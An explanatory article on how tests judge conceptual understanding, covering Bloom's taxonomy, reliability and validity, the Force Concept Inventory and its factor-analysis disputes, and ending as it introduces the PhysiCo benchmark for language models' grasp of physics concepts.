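# Summative assessment of conceptual understanding, in students and in language models

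## How teachers use a final test to judge whether a student understands a concept

A summative assessment is a test, usually an end-of-unit test or final exam, that a teacher gives after a period of teaching to judge what a student has learned. Some of these tests assess whether a student understands a concept, which is a general idea with rules for what falls under it, such as gravity or slant rhyme. One question is rarely enough to judge this, because a student can recite a definition without being able to use it. Teachers therefore ask several questions about the same concept, some that need only recall and others that require the student to apply the concept in an unfamiliar setting. Since 2025, some researchers have explicitly used this method to test whether large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, understand concepts. How far a score supports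 such a claim is an old question in educational measurement, the field that studies tests and what people infer from them, and most of the vocabulary for answering it comes from that field.

### One test, two uses

Teachers also test while they are still teaching so that they can adjust their lessons, which is called formative assessment. For example, a teacher might ask the class a question, see that half the pupils have mixed up mass and weight, and explain the difference again.

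The philosopher Michael Scriven introduced the terms "formative evaluation" and "summative evaluation" in 1967 to describe ways of judging curricula rather than pupils. Formative evaluation took place while a course was still being developed, so that its makers could fix its faults, and summative evaluation took place at or near the end of development. *Revisiting and Expanding Scriven's Fallacies About Formative and Summative Evaluation* (Clinton and Hattie, 2024) traces the distinction to a dispute between Scriven and the psychologist Lee Cronbach, who thought evaluation did the most good while a course could still change. Benjamin Bloom and two co-authors applied the terms to testing students in a 1971 handbook, and schools have used them that way since.

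Clinton and Hattie argue that anyone can read any test formatively or summatively, and they think Bloom's handbook started the habit of treating these two uses as two kinds of test. They borrow an analogy from the evaluator Robert Stake, in which the cook's tasting of the soup is formative and the guests' tasting of the same soup is summative. They also report that teachers wanted the developers of e-asTTle, a New Zealand system of school tests, to call the tests "formative assessments", but at first used them mostly for summative purposes. In *Assessment to support learning*, Harlen and Gardner take the same position on classroom tests, though they accept the short names "formative assessment" and "summative assessment" as long as everyone remembers that the difference is one of purpose.

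A teacher can use the same quiz for both summative and formative assessment. Suppose she gives a ten-question quiz on a Friday. Copying the marks into the end-of-term report is a summative use. The quiz is also formative if she notices that seven pupils chose the same wrong option and reteaches the point on Monday.

The evidence a teacher needs depends on whether she is making a formative or a summative judgment. Wynne Harlen and Mary James (1997) pointed out that when a pupil manages a skill on Tuesday but not on Thursday, the inconsistency is useful information to a formative assessor, while a summative assessor treats it as error. The stakes also differ. Michael Kane and Saskia Wools, in a chapter of Brookhart and McMillan's *Classroom Assessment and Educational Measurement* (2020), observe that a wrong conclusion inside a classroom is seldom catastrophic, whereas the results of a high-stakes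 examination inform decisions made far from the classroom. Scriven nevertheless considered it a fallacy that formative evaluation can be more casual, since a bad correction partway through sends the whole course the wrong way.

### From a few answers to a whole concept

A student who understands gravity can use it in an open-ended range of tasks, such as explaining the tides, predicting what happens to a key dropped on the Moon, or spotting a mistake in a science-fiction film. A test has room for only a few such tasks, so the teacher uses the answers to judge how the student would do on the rest, including tasks nobody has thought of yet. Measurement specialists call understanding a construct, meaning a quality that a test is meant to measure but that nobody can observe directly.

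Kane and Wools show that a broader claim about a student needs more evidence, and a reason to think that the evidence carries over. If a student solves one mathematics problem, we can safely say that the student solved that problem. To say that the student can solve problems of that kind, we would want to see the student solve several. To say how competent the student is in algebra, we would want a sample of tasks that represents algebra, perhaps from different days and settings. Kane calls the written-out chain of steps from the student's performance to the claim an interpretation/use argument. Each step rests on a warrant, a general rule for inferring that kind of claim from that kind of data, and the warrant needs its own backing. For the step from a few problems to the whole of algebra, the backing would be evidence that the sample is large and varied enough.

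When a teacher is judging understanding, the variety of questions on a test matters more than their number. Harlen and Gardner describe the ideas worth understanding as ones that apply across different contexts, so that a learner sees what links two situations that look nothing alike. Memorising facts or a fixed procedure does not give a student that ability. If thirty questions can all be answered with the same memorised procedure, they are weak evidence of understanding, however many the student gets right. Teachers therefore need a way to tell what kind of thinking each question requires.

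### How deep a question goes

The scheme most teachers meet is Bloom's taxonomy, which Bloom and his collaborators published in 1956. It had six categories: knowledge, comprehension, application, analysis, synthesis and evaluation. In 2001, a group of psychologists, curriculum theorists and testing specialists revised it, changing the nouns to verbs and moving creation to the top. According to *A Revision of Bloom's Taxonomy* (Krathwohl, 2002), the original categories ran from simple to complex, and Bloom's group assumed that they formed a cumulative hierarchy. Later research has disputed that assumption.

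The revised levels are these:

- Remember: retrieve relevant knowledge from long-term memory, by recognising or recalling it.
- Understand: construct meaning from what one has heard, read or seen. Explaining, summarising, comparing and finding an example all belong here.
- Apply: carry out a procedure in a given situation, whether the task is a familiar one or not.
- Analyze: break material into parts and work out how the parts relate to one another and to the whole.
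- Evaluate: make judgments based on criteria and standards.
- Create: put elements together into a coherent whole, or reorganise them into a new pattern.

The second level, "understand", causes some confusion because the taxonomy uses the word narrowly, to mean roughly the ability to put an idea in one's own words. A teacher who asks whether a student understands gravity usually means all six levels. The revision also added a second dimension, the kind of knowledge involved. *Revised Bloom's Taxonomy* (2018), a worksheet for course designers, is a grid that crosses the six levels with kinds of knowledge such as factual and conceptual. A student can therefore merely remember conceptual knowledge, as when a class learns a law by heart.

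Two other schemes are common. John Biggs and Kevin Collis published SOLO (Structure of the Observed Learning Outcome) in 1982. It grades the answer rather than the question, so two students can answer the same question at different levels. A prestructural answer misses the point; a unistructural answer uses one relevant aspect; a multistructural answer lists several without connecting them; a relational answer connects them; and an extended abstract answer applies the idea to a new area. Norman Webb's Depth of Knowledge, from 1997, has four levels: recall, skills and concepts, strategic thinking, and extended thinking. Extended thinking is for work that takes planning over days or weeks. Webb designed the scheme to check whether a state's tests required as much thought as its curriculum standards did.

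A question's difficulty depends on how many people get it wrong, while its depth depends on what it requires a person to do. "In which year did Henry Cavendish publish his measurement of the density of the Earth?" requires only recall, yet almost everybody would fail it (the answer is 1798). "An apple has a mass of 0.1 kg. Multiply its mass by 10 newtons per kilogram to find its weight" requires application, and nearly every fifteen-year-old would pass. A test-maker can therefore make a test harder without making it deeper by choosing more obscure facts. For the same reason, a drop in scores from shallower to deeper questions proves little until somebody has checked that the deeper questions didn't also have longer texts or harder arithmetic.

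### A six-question test on gravity

Suppose a physics teacher has finished a unit on gravity and writes one question for each level of the revised taxonomy. Maya, an invented student of about sixteen, answers as follows.

| Level | Question | Maya's answer | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remember | State how the gravitational force between two bodies depends on their masses and the distance between them. | It grows with the product of the masses and shrinks with the square of the distance. | Right |
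| Understand | Explain in your own words why the Earth does not visibly rise to meet a falling hammer. | The hammer pulls the Earth just as hard, but the Earth has so much mass that it hardly moves. | Right |
| Apply | A probe weighs 900 newtons on the ground, one Earth radius from the Earth's centre. How strong is the pull on it at three Earth radii from the centre? | 900 divided by 9, so 100 newtons. | Right |
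| Analyze | Astronauts float inside a space station 400 km up. Which of these accounts for it: their distance from the Earth, the lack of air outside, or the station's motion? | The distance. They are too far away for gravity to reach them. | Wrong |
| Evaluate | A pupil drops a coin and a feather, sees the coin land first, and concludes that gravity makes heavy things fall faster. How good is the evidence? | Poor. The air slows the feather more. Try it in a tube with no air. | Right |
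| Create | Design a way to measure the strength of gravity on the Moon with a string, a small weight, a ruler and a stopwatch. | It cannot work, because the weight would float and the string would stay slack. | Wrong |

Maya got four out of six. The teacher may conclude that she can state the law and can calculate with it when the question gives her the quantities. In both wrong answers, she seems to believe that gravity stops somewhere above the atmosphere, and knowing this is more useful than knowing the total. At the station's height, the Earth's pull is still about 89% of its strength on the ground, and the astronauts float because they and the station are falling around the Earth together. A weight on a string would also swing on the Moon, though more slowly, so the time of a swing and the length of the string give the answer.

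On the third question, Maya correctly calculated a pull of 100 newtons on a probe about 12,700 km above the ground, roughly thirty times as high as the station. She then wrote that 400 km is too far for gravity to reach. She probably divided by nine because the question resembled others that required dividing by a square, and never connected the number with a probe in space. Her correct answer may show little more than that she can follow a procedure. The teacher cannot be sure from one sheet of paper, but she could find out by asking Maya whether the Earth pulls on the Moon.

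The teacher also cannot conclude that Maya understands two-thirds of gravity, because the concept doesn't divide into equal portions with one question for each. Nor can she conclude that Maya is weak at analysing and creating. Both questions Maya missed are about space, and the test has only one question at each level, so either the level or the topic could explain her mistakes. To separate the two, the test would need several topics at every level, including an analysis question set on the ground.

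The labels in the left-hand column are also not fully reliable, because a question's depth depends partly on what the person answering has seen before. If the class dropped a coin and a feather last week and the teacher explained the result, Maya's answer to the fifth question is recall, whatever the wording. Teachers know roughly what their pupils have seen, which is one reason their tests can be so short.

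### Guessing, error and reliability

Five of the six questions were open-ended, so a student who knew nothing would score close to zero on them. The space-station question offered three accounts to choose from, and there a blind guess would be right one time in three. On multiple-choice questions guessing pays. With four options and a blind guess, the chance level, the score that guessing alone would give, is 25%. The usual correction starts from a simple picture in which the student knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses on the others. With chance level c, the share correct will on average be

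p = k + (1 − k)c.

Solving for k gives the correction for guessing:

k = (p − c) / (1 − c).

A student who answers 70% of four-option questions correctly gets a corrected score of (0.70 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.60. On true-false questions, where c is 0.5, the same 70% becomes 0.40. A score at chance level becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1.

The formula rests on the crude assumption that students who don't know an answer guess blindly. Students who can rule out two options guess better than chance, so the formula credits them with knowing more answers than they do. It credits students with knowing fewer answers than they do when a test has good distractors, which are wrong options written to match common misconceptions. On the space-station question, for example, Maya would choose "too far away" rather than guess blindly. A student with enough misconceptions can score below chance, which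 makes the corrected score negative. A negative score looks absurd as a share of knowledge, but a teacher can infer from it that the student has misconceptions as well as gaps in knowledge.

Luck also enters through the choice of questions. Harlen and Gardner stress that even if every question were unambiguous and every marker faultless, the overall score would still contain error, because a different selection of questions could have given a different result. If we treat the n questions on a test as a random draw from all those that the teacher might have set, the standard error of the share correct is

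√( p(1 − p) / n ).

For Maya, with p = 4/6 and n = 6, the standard error is 0.19, or 19 percentage points. The formula is only a rough guide with so few questions. The exact 95% confidence interval for the share of all such questions she would get right runs from 22% to 96%, which rules out very little. At 70% correct, it takes 84 questions to bring the standard error down to 5 points, and halving it again takes four times as many because the error shrinks with the square root of n. Correcting for guessing divides the standard error by 1 − c, so 5 points become 6.7 on a four-option test.

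The formula fails for a perfect score because it gives an error of zero. A student who would get only 61% of all such questions right still has about one chance in twenty of answering six out of six correctly. The difference between two test-takers' scores is less certain than either score alone. If one student gets 70% on a hundred questions and another gets 76% on a different hundred, the standard error of the difference is about 6 points, as large as the difference. Giving both students the same questions usually helps, because neither can get an easier set.

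Reliability is the broader notion of how stable a score would be if the teacher repeated the test or gave an equivalent one. In classical test theory, the standard account since the early twentieth century, a person's observed score is a true score plus random error, where the true score is the average over endless repetitions. The reliability coefficient is the share of the variation in observed scores that comes from variation in true scores. Testers can estimate it by correlating scores on two equivalent forms of a test, or on one form given twice, or by checking how closely the parts of a single test agree with one another. The most common index of agreement between parts is coefficient alpha. The typical error in a student's score is the standard deviation of the scores multiplied by the square root of one minus the reliability. If the scores in a year group have a standard deviation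 of 15 points and the reliability is 0.84, that error is 6 points.

A test's reliability coefficient depends on the population taking it. The same test will look less reliable in a class where everybody is about equally good, because students' true scores vary less and error makes up a larger share of the variation in their results. The coefficient also depends on what the testers held fixed. Cronbach's alpha from a single sitting doesn't show whether a student would have done as well the following week.

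Testers should vary the wording of questions when they assess language models. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review of psychological research on language models, cites experiments in which trivial changes to the prompt, such as extra spaces or different punctuation, changed accuracy by as much as 76 percentage points. No teacher would expect a pupil's grasp of gravity to depend on an extra space. A tester who uses only one wording will miss this variation, and the score will look more stable than it is.

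A highly reliable test can still measure the wrong thing. A mistake in the teacher's answer key, for example, will recur in every repetition of the test without making the scores any less stable. Harlen and Gardner argue that pursuing reliability can even do harm, because it favours closed questions with fixed answers, which are poorly suited to assessing learning that depends on deep understanding.

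### What a score can mean

Validity concerns whether a score measures what its users take it to measure. The standard reference is *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which the American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) have published jointly since 1966. Courts and policy documents cite it, according to *Results of NCME Survey on Revisions to the 2014 Standards*, and a revision is under way. The 2014 edition defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support the interpretation of test scores for a proposed use. When the interpretation concerns a construct such as understanding, this is called construct validity. The evidence for validity comes from five sources.

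- Content. Specialists compare the questions with a description of what the construct covers. The gravity test has nothing about tides or about orbits of planets, so a claim that Maya understands gravity would go beyond it.
- Response processes. Researchers find out how test-takers arrive at their answers, by asking them to think aloud or by recording drafts, eye movements and response times. If the claim is about reasoning, the students had better be reasoning and not following a memorised routine.
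- Internal structure. The pattern of right and wrong answers across questions should fit the theory of the construct. If six questions all measure a single ability, students who get one of them right should be likelier to get the others right too.
- Relations to other variables. Scores should go along with other measures of the same construct, less so with measures of different ones, and with later performance if the test is there to predict it.
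- Consequences. People look at what happens when somebody uses the scores, and trace any harm back to its cause. If slow readers fail the gravity test because its questions are wordy, that counts against the interpretation. A gap between two groups that reflects a real gap in what they know does not.

Two faults come up under most of these headings, and a short multiple-choice test may well have both. The first is construct underrepresentation, in which a test measures too little of the construct, as when a reading comprehension test uses only one type of text. The second is construct-irrelevant variance, in which scores depend on something the test is not meant to measure, such as reading speed in a physics test.

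Response processes are the hardest of the five to infer from a marked script. *Student Epistemological Framing on Paper-Based Assessments* (Shar, Russ and Laverty, 2021) opens with an exam question about Diego, who weighs 71 kg on his scale at home and then stands on it in an elevator accelerating upwards at 3 m/s². Students must work out what the scale reads. Shar and colleagues imagine a student who takes force equals mass times acceleration, puts Diego's weight on one side and the elevator's acceleration on the other, and gets 232 kg. (The right answer is about 93 kg.) They suggest that she may have done this because she thought the exam required her to find a familiar formula and fill it in, rather than because she had not learned the physics. To investigate, they held think-aloud interviews with undergraduates who took short physics tests individually. Students mostly kept to one approach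 throughout a problem, but features of the question could prompt a change. Formula-matching can therefore produce a right answer without understanding, as perhaps with Maya's probe, or a wrong answer from a student who might have reasoned well if the question had looked less like an exercise.

The psychologist Samuel Messick argued in 1989 that validity is a single judgement of how well the evidence and theory support the inferences and actions that people base on a score. The five sources are therefore not separate types of validity, unlike the content validity and predictive validity of older textbooks, where a test could have one type without another. On Messick's view, no test is valid in itself. The same mathematics test, with the same marks, may be a sound basis for placing pupils in next year's classes and a poor one for rating their teachers.

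Kane turned this into a procedure in which the evaluator writes down each step from the answers to the claim, then tests the steps that look weakest. Kane and Wools quote Cronbach's advice that the job of validation is "to find out what might be wrong" with an interpretation. The amount of work depends on the claim. If a teacher says only that a pupil can add two-digit numbers laid out in a row, a decent sample of such sums is nearly all she needs. A claim that the pupil understands addition depends on more steps, and it is unsupported if any of them fails.

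Critics of the definition in the *Standards* object that it combines two questions, what a score means and whether a particular use of it is justified, and that evidence about the first may not help answer the second. Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, sees combining interpretation and use into one idea as progress after a century of argument. The psychologist Denny Borsboom and his colleagues made a more radical objection in 2004. They argued that a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists in the test-taker and differences in it cause differences in the score, and that correlations, however strong, cannot substitute for these conditions.

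The disagreement seldom changes what a teacher does with schoolchildren, because nobody doubts that children can understand things, but it matters a good deal when the test-taker is of a new kind, such as a language model. Lin sides partly with Borsboom, arguing that good statistics on a model's answers don't establish what, if anything, in the model the score refers to. The problem also arises on Messick's and Kane's view. A teacher can infer from six answers that a student understands a concept because of long experience with how people come to get such questions right, and that inference needs new support when the respondent is a model.

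## The Force Concept Inventory, a test of physics concepts for students

Physics teachers have decades of evidence on how far a test score supports a claim that students understand, and much of it concerns the Force Concept Inventory. This test covers force and motion as Isaac Newton described them and requires no calculation. It is a concept inventory, a research-based multiple-choice test of one set of concepts whose wrong options come from students' misconceptions. *Force Concept Inventory* (Hestenes, Wells and Swackhamer, 1992) introduced the test with 29 questions, and a 1995 revision increased the number to 30. Each question has five options, so the chance level is 20%.

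### How misconceptions became wrong answers

The inventory grew out of an older test, the Mechanics Diagnostic. Halloun and Hestenes (1985), in *The initial knowledge state of college physics students*, tried out versions of that test over three years on more than 1,000 college students. In the early versions, students wrote their answers in their own words. The researchers then used the most common mistaken answers as the wrong options in a multiple-choice test. They had 11 graduate students take it to confirm that physicists agreed on every right answer, and interviewed 22 introductory students to check that beginners understood the questions. The interviewed students almost always repeated their written answers and could usually give reasons for them, so they had probably not been guessing.

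Hestenes and colleagues kept about half of these questions and built the new test around what they saw as the six parts of the concept of force: kinematics (the description of motion by position, velocity and acceleration), each of Newton's three laws, the rule for adding forces, and the kinds of force, such as friction and gravity. They thought a student needs all six. They also counted 28 misconceptions and matched each to the wrong options that suggest a student holds it. One of the most persistent is "impetus", the belief that a moving object carries a supply of force that keeps it going until the supply runs out. This contradicts Newton's first law, by which an object keeps its speed and direction unless a net force acts on it.

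In one question, students compare the forces that a heavy truck and a small car exert on each other when they collide. By Newton's third law, the forces are equal in size and opposite in direction. The collision affects the car more because the car is lighter. If the truck has ten times the car's mass, the same force gives the car ten times the truck's acceleration. Students who answer that the truck exerts the larger force seem to think of a collision as a fight in which the bigger or more active party pushes harder. Hestenes and colleagues call this the dominance principle. Another wrong option is that neither vehicle exerts a force and the car is crushed because it was in the way. Students who choose it may believe that obstacles such as walls and chairs never push on anything, and they need a different lesson from students who believe in the dominance principle.

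Teachers are not very good at predicting which wrong answers students will choose. Maries and Singh (2013), in *Exploring Pedagogical Content Knowledge of Physics Instructors and Teaching Assistants*, asked 30 physics instructors and 25 graduate students at the University of Pittsburgh to pick the most popular wrong option for each question, and compared their picks with the answers of about 900 introductory students. Both groups did better than random guessing but missed many common difficulties, and experienced instructors did no better than newer ones. A test-maker who wrote the wrong options from intuition would probably miss many of the same difficulties.

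Swackhamer, a high-school physics teacher who helped make the inventory, also interviewed 20 students about the finished questions and found that most had firm reasons for their choices. Students who had the relevant Newtonian concept rarely chose a wrong option, but students who lacked it fairly often chose the right option for a wrong reason. On one question about friction, for example, a student who believed that impetus fades could reach the right answer. Hestenes and colleagues therefore treat any score below about 80% as an upper limit on what the student understands. They also dropped two questions that students misread more often than not, because a wrong answer might only have meant poor reading.

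Hestenes interviewed 16 beginning graduate students in physics about the questions they had missed. Although they had already passed several years of physics examinations, three of them did not understand Newton's third law, and none of the three could correctly draw the forces on two vehicles in contact. He led each of them to see that if the forces the vehicles exerted on each other were unequal, the two vehicles together would speed up with nothing outside pushing them.

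### Solving problems without the concepts

According to Hestenes and colleagues, most physics professors at first thought the inventory's questions were too trivial to ask, and were then shocked by their own students' scores. Among 612 students in regular high-school physics courses in Arizona, the average score was 27% before the course, not far above chance, and 48% after it. In a calculus-based course at Arizona State University, the average rose from 52% to 63%.

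Good grades did not guarantee a good score on the Mechanics Diagnostic. In the courses that Halloun and Hestenes studied in 1985, grades depended almost entirely on exams that consisted mostly of physics problems. Students who earned an A, about a tenth of those who finished, averaged only about 75% on the diagnostic at the end of the course. Four professors with quite different lecturing styles taught the university course, and one of them had won two teaching awards, but their classes all made about the same small gain.

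Eric Mazur, a physicist at Harvard, read these results in 1990 and did not believe they applied to his students. In *Confessions of a converted lecturer*, Mazur (2007) recalls that when he gave them the test, one student asked whether to answer as he had taught them or "by the way I think about these things". The class scored barely higher on it than on a midterm exam about the rotation of solid bodies, although he had thought the midterm was far harder.

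He then began putting two questions on the same physics into one examination. In 1991 the pair was about electric circuits. The conventional problem gave the values of the batteries and resistors, and students had to set up and solve two equations to find a current and a voltage. The conceptual problem showed three identical bulbs in series with a battery, and a switch that let the current bypass the third bulb. Students had to say what would rise, fall or stay the same when the switch was closed. Closing it leaves two bulbs in the circuit instead of three, so the current rises (by half, if each bulb's resistance stays constant) and the remaining two bulbs get brighter.

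The class averaged 6.9 out of 10 on the conventional problem and 4.9 on the conceptual one. For 52% of the students, the two scores were within three points of each other, while 39% did substantially worse on the conceptual problem and only 9% did worse on the conventional one. Some students got full marks for the calculation and zero on the conceptual question about the bulbs. More than 40% of the class believed that closing the switch would leave the battery's current unchanged, and many of these students still solved the equations correctly.

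The average marks on one pair of questions don't show much, because the two questions differed in format and marking as well as in the thinking they required. But Mazur saw the same pattern in many other pairs that semester, and the students' mistakes are better evidence than their marks. A student who believes that the current stays the same when a bulb drops out of the circuit misunderstands circuits, even if she can use the equations correctly. People, too, can state a law and calculate with it without understanding it, as Maya perhaps did with her probe.

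### Hake's survey of 6,542 students

Mazur began stopping his lectures every few minutes to pose a conceptual question. He had students answer it alone, told them to convince their neighbours, and had them answer again. His class's average end-of-course score on the inventory rose from 78% in 1990 to 85% in 1991. It was hard to judge whether other teachers could expect similar results, because their students started from very different levels, and a class that starts at 70% has less room to improve than one that starts at 30%.

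Richard Hake, a physicist at Indiana University, dealt with this by dividing the improvement by the largest improvement possible. He called the result the average normalised gain:

g = (average after − average before) / (100 − average before).

The average in the Arizona State course rose from 52% to 63%, so g is 11/48, or 0.23. Wells, who co-wrote the inventory, taught a high school honours class whose average rose from 42% to 78%, which gives a g of 36/58, or 0.62. Across the courses Hake studied, the plain gain was smaller where students had started higher (a correlation of −0.49), but the normalised gain had almost no relation to the starting level (+0.02), as Hake intended.

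Hake's *Interactive-engagement vs traditional methods* (1998) reported results for 6,542 students in 62 high school, college and university courses. Most students had taken the inventory before and after the course, and some had taken the older Mechanics Diagnostic. Hake sorted the courses by their teachers' descriptions. Fourteen were traditional, relying on lectures, step-by-step laboratory exercises and routine problems, and their average normalised gain was 0.23 (standard deviation 0.04). The other 48 made substantial use of "interactive engagement", in which students work on ideas and get immediate feedback from each other or the teacher. Their average was 0.48 (standard deviation 0.14). All the traditional courses and seven of the interactive ones had gains below 0.30, and no course had a gain above 0.70.

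Hake had asked for the data in talks and on mailing lists, and he acknowledged that this would favour outstanding courses, because teachers seldom publicise poor results. We therefore cannot infer from his averages what a typical interactive course achieves. Nobody assigned teachers to methods at random either, so the keenest teachers may have been the ones who adopted the new methods. Hake was asking a narrower question, whether interactive methods can raise gains well beyond the traditional level, and the survey is good evidence that they can. At the five institutions where he could compare both kinds of course, gains were higher in the interactive ones by 0.23 to 0.33.

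In 30 of the surveyed courses, students had also taken the Mechanics Baseline test, which involves more problem solving. The course averages on the inventory and the Baseline test had a correlation of 0.91. This is compatible with Mazur's result, because averages over whole courses hide the students who do well on one kind of test and badly on the other, and because the Baseline problems require more conceptual thinking than textbook exercises do. The correlation is weaker for individual students. Halloun and Hestenes found a correlation of about 0.56 between scores on the Mechanics Diagnostic, taken before the course, and total examination marks.

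### The dispute over what the inventory measures

If the concept of force has six parts, students' answers might reflect them. Researchers check for this with factor analysis, which finds groups of questions that students tend to get right or wrong together. Suppose a class takes a test with ten sums and ten spelling questions. Students who get one sum right will tend to get the other sums right, and likewise with the spellings, but skill at sums will be a poor predictor of skill at spelling. A computer can recover the two groups from the table of right and wrong answers alone. It looks for a few hidden quantities, called factors, such that each question's score is roughly a weighted sum of them. The weights are called loadings, and all ten sums would have high loadings on the same factor. The researcher still has to decide what each factor means and how many to keep, because each extra factor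 accounts for a little more of the variation.

Huffman and Heller (1995), in *What Does the Force Concept Inventory Actually Measure?*, applied this method to the inventory. They found two factors in the answers of 145 high-school students, and identified them as Newton's third law and kinds of force. They found only the second factor in the answers of 750 university students. They concluded that the questions were only loosely related, and that teachers should be cautious about using the inventory to measure students' understanding of a "force concept".

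Hestenes and Halloun (1995), in *Interpreting the Force Concept Inventory*, replied that the six parts describe Newton's concept, the standard for judging students' answers, and were never meant to describe how students think. Most students in such samples have not yet acquired the concept, and their beliefs about motion are fragmentary and sometimes contradictory, so there is no reason to expect their right answers to group by Newtonian topic. On this account, the total score measures how close a student has come to the standard. Hestenes and Halloun set the threshold for beginning to use Newtonian ideas coherently at 60% and regarded anyone above 85% as a confirmed Newtonian thinker.

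The argument then narrowed to high scorers. Heller and Huffman pointed to 103 university students who had scored above 85%. If these students had a coherent concept, their answers to related questions ought to be correlated, yet only 22 of the 300 correlations that could be calculated were above 0.19. Halloun and Hestenes, in *The search for conceptual coherence in FCI data*, objected to the statistic itself. For two questions, let a be the number of students who get both wrong, d the number who get both right, and b and c the numbers who get only one or only the other right. The correlation is

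r = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)).

When nearly all of 500 students know the physics, r depends on which of them happen to make mistakes. If they all answer both questions correctly, r is undefined because it is zero divided by zero. If one student misses both questions and the others miss neither, r is 1. If one student misses only the first question and another misses only the second, r is −0.002. The class understands the physics equally well in all three cases.

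Halloun and Hestenes are right about this, and low correlations among people who answer almost everything correctly are not evidence of incoherence. But for the same reason, they were wrong to guarantee in their first reply that the questions would correlate almost perfectly in a group of physics professors. Professors would make so few mistakes that most of the correlations would be meaningless or undefined. Evidence that a high score reflects coherent understanding therefore has to come from interviews and other tests, not from correlations among high scorers' answers.

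Both sides accepted that a low score shows that a student lacks the Newtonian concept, and both advised against splitting the test into six separate scores. They disagreed about what "measuring understanding" requires. Huffman and Heller looked for an organised concept in the student's mind, while Hestenes and Halloun were content to measure how far the student was from an external standard. Borsboom's definition of validity would support Huffman and Heller, since it requires an attribute in the test-taker that causes the score.

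### Larger samples and newer statistics

Later studies with more students found more factors, though not the original six. Scott, Schumayer and Gray (2012), in *Exploratory factor analysis of a Force Concept Inventory data set*, analysed answers from 2,109 people. A single factor accounted for a substantial part of the variation, but they judged five to be the best number. Studies disagree partly because they use different rules for how many factors to keep. Huffman and Heller kept a factor only if it explained at least 5 to 10% more of the variation, and a less strict rule keeps more factors.

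Other researchers turned to item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate test-takers' ability and items' difficulty together from a table of answers. In a common version, the probability that a student of ability θ gets a question right is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where b is the question's difficulty and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates stronger students from weaker ones. A student whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. With a = 1, a student one unit above the difficulty has a 73% chance, and with a = 2 the chance is 88%. The model can also give each student several abilities instead of one, which makes it a relative of factor analysis with better tests for how many abilities the answers call for.

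In *Multi-Dimensional Item Response Theory and the Force Concept Inventory*, Stewart, Zabriskie and colleagues (2018) fitted multidimensional item response models to 4,716 sets of answers from one American university. A model with nine abilities fitted best, but a good deal of this structure was unrelated to physics. Some questions come in blocks about the same described situation, and some pairs of questions are very similar, so answers to them correlate for that reason alone. When Stewart and colleagues removed the duplicates and most of the blocked questions, they found six factors, which bore little relation to the structure of Newtonian mechanics.

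They had more success when they first wrote down what an expert needs to know to answer each question, and allowed the model to connect questions only through shared knowledge. The best model of this kind separated Newton's first law from his second, and motion along a line from motion in three dimensions. It also fitted the answers better than the 1992 scheme did. Students' correct answers therefore follow Newtonian concepts to some extent, but the 1992 scheme did not describe this pattern accurately, and researchers found it only after building the physics into the model.

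Item response theory can also help show whether a question is unfair. Men usually score higher than women on the inventory, although Maries and Singh report that the two groups do about equally well on other measures such as final examinations. To control for any real difference in knowledge, researchers compare men and women with the same estimated ability and look for questions that one group still gets right more often. In the same university's data, Adrienne Traxler and her colleagues found eight questions that substantially favoured men and two that favoured women. They proposed a 19-question version without these and other questions that worked poorly.

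The situations in the questions may be part of the reason. Laura McCullough rewrote the inventory, replacing its abstract and stereotypically masculine settings with everyday ones and ones more familiar to women. According to Maries and Singh's summary of her results, men's overall scores fell and women's stayed about the same, though scores on some questions moved in other directions. A change of setting should make no difference to someone who has the general concept, so these results suggest that the score depends partly on familiarity with the examples.

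### How far the evidence reaches

Of the five sources of validity evidence, the inventory is strongest on content. Hestenes and Halloun reported in 1995 that many physics professors had examined the questions and none had seriously disputed which answer was the most Newtonian. But this evidence only supports claims about what the questions cover. Students choose among answers and never have to produce one, and Hestenes and Halloun conceded that Newtonian physics takes more than recognizing the right answer.

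The interviews also provide unusually good evidence on response processes, but only for students who reason their way to an answer. Hestenes and colleagues warned that students can memorise the answers, and that a score gained this way means little. The warning applies equally to the language models that researchers have since tested on the inventory. Scores also have reasonably strong relations to other variables, especially when averaged over whole courses.

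Internal structure is the weakest of the five. Scores are stable enough. Persson (2018), in *Evaluating the Force Concept Inventory for different student groups*, found reliabilities between 0.84 and 0.90 among engineering and physics students in Norway. But the factor studies differ on which components make up the total score. The test is also less able to distinguish between high-scoring students. After their course, the physics students in Persson's study averaged 86%, and half of the questions no longer distinguished well between the stronger and weaker students in that group.

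The inventory persuaded many physicists to change how they taught, but some of its questions favour men, so using it to compare groups requires care. Comparing courses by their scores can also mislead. *Comparing large lecture mechanics curricula using the Force Concept Inventory* (Caballero, Greco and colleagues, 2018) studied more than 5,000 students at the Georgia Institute of Technology, some of whom took a traditional mechanics course and some a redesigned one built around a few general principles. The two groups started with similar averages, 48.9% and 47.4%, but the traditional group finished at 71.3% and the other at 59.3%. The traditional course had given a larger share of its lectures and homework to the topics on the inventory, which may explain much of the gap. A department that chose between the two courses on these scores would be judging them on only one part of mechanics.

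## PhysiCo, a summative assessment of physics concepts for language models

In *The Stochastic Parrot on LLM's Shoulder*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), from WeChat AI, the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Johns Hopkins University, gave language models a final test of physics concepts called PhysiCo. This benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, covers 52 high-school concepts such as gravity, buoyancy and inertia. The better models recognised nearly all of the concepts from a written definition, but did much worse when the concepts were shown in small coloured grids, which people found easy. Yu and colleagues took this as evidence that the models repeat physics without understanding it. However, the easy questions used words and photographs while the hard ones used grids, so it is difficult to tell how much of the large gap is due to physics.

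### What it means to call a model a parrot

The title refers to a phrase from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), which described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using probabilities of how these forms combine and without reference to meaning. In lecture slides, the linguist Emily Bender (2024) defines meaning as a relationship between linguistic form, such as marks on a page, and something outside language. On this view, a model trained only on text has been trained on many sentences about falling apples but has nothing outside language to connect them to. In a later post, *Stochastic Parrots*, Bender describes the phrase as one of several attempts to make vivid what language models do when people use them to produce text.

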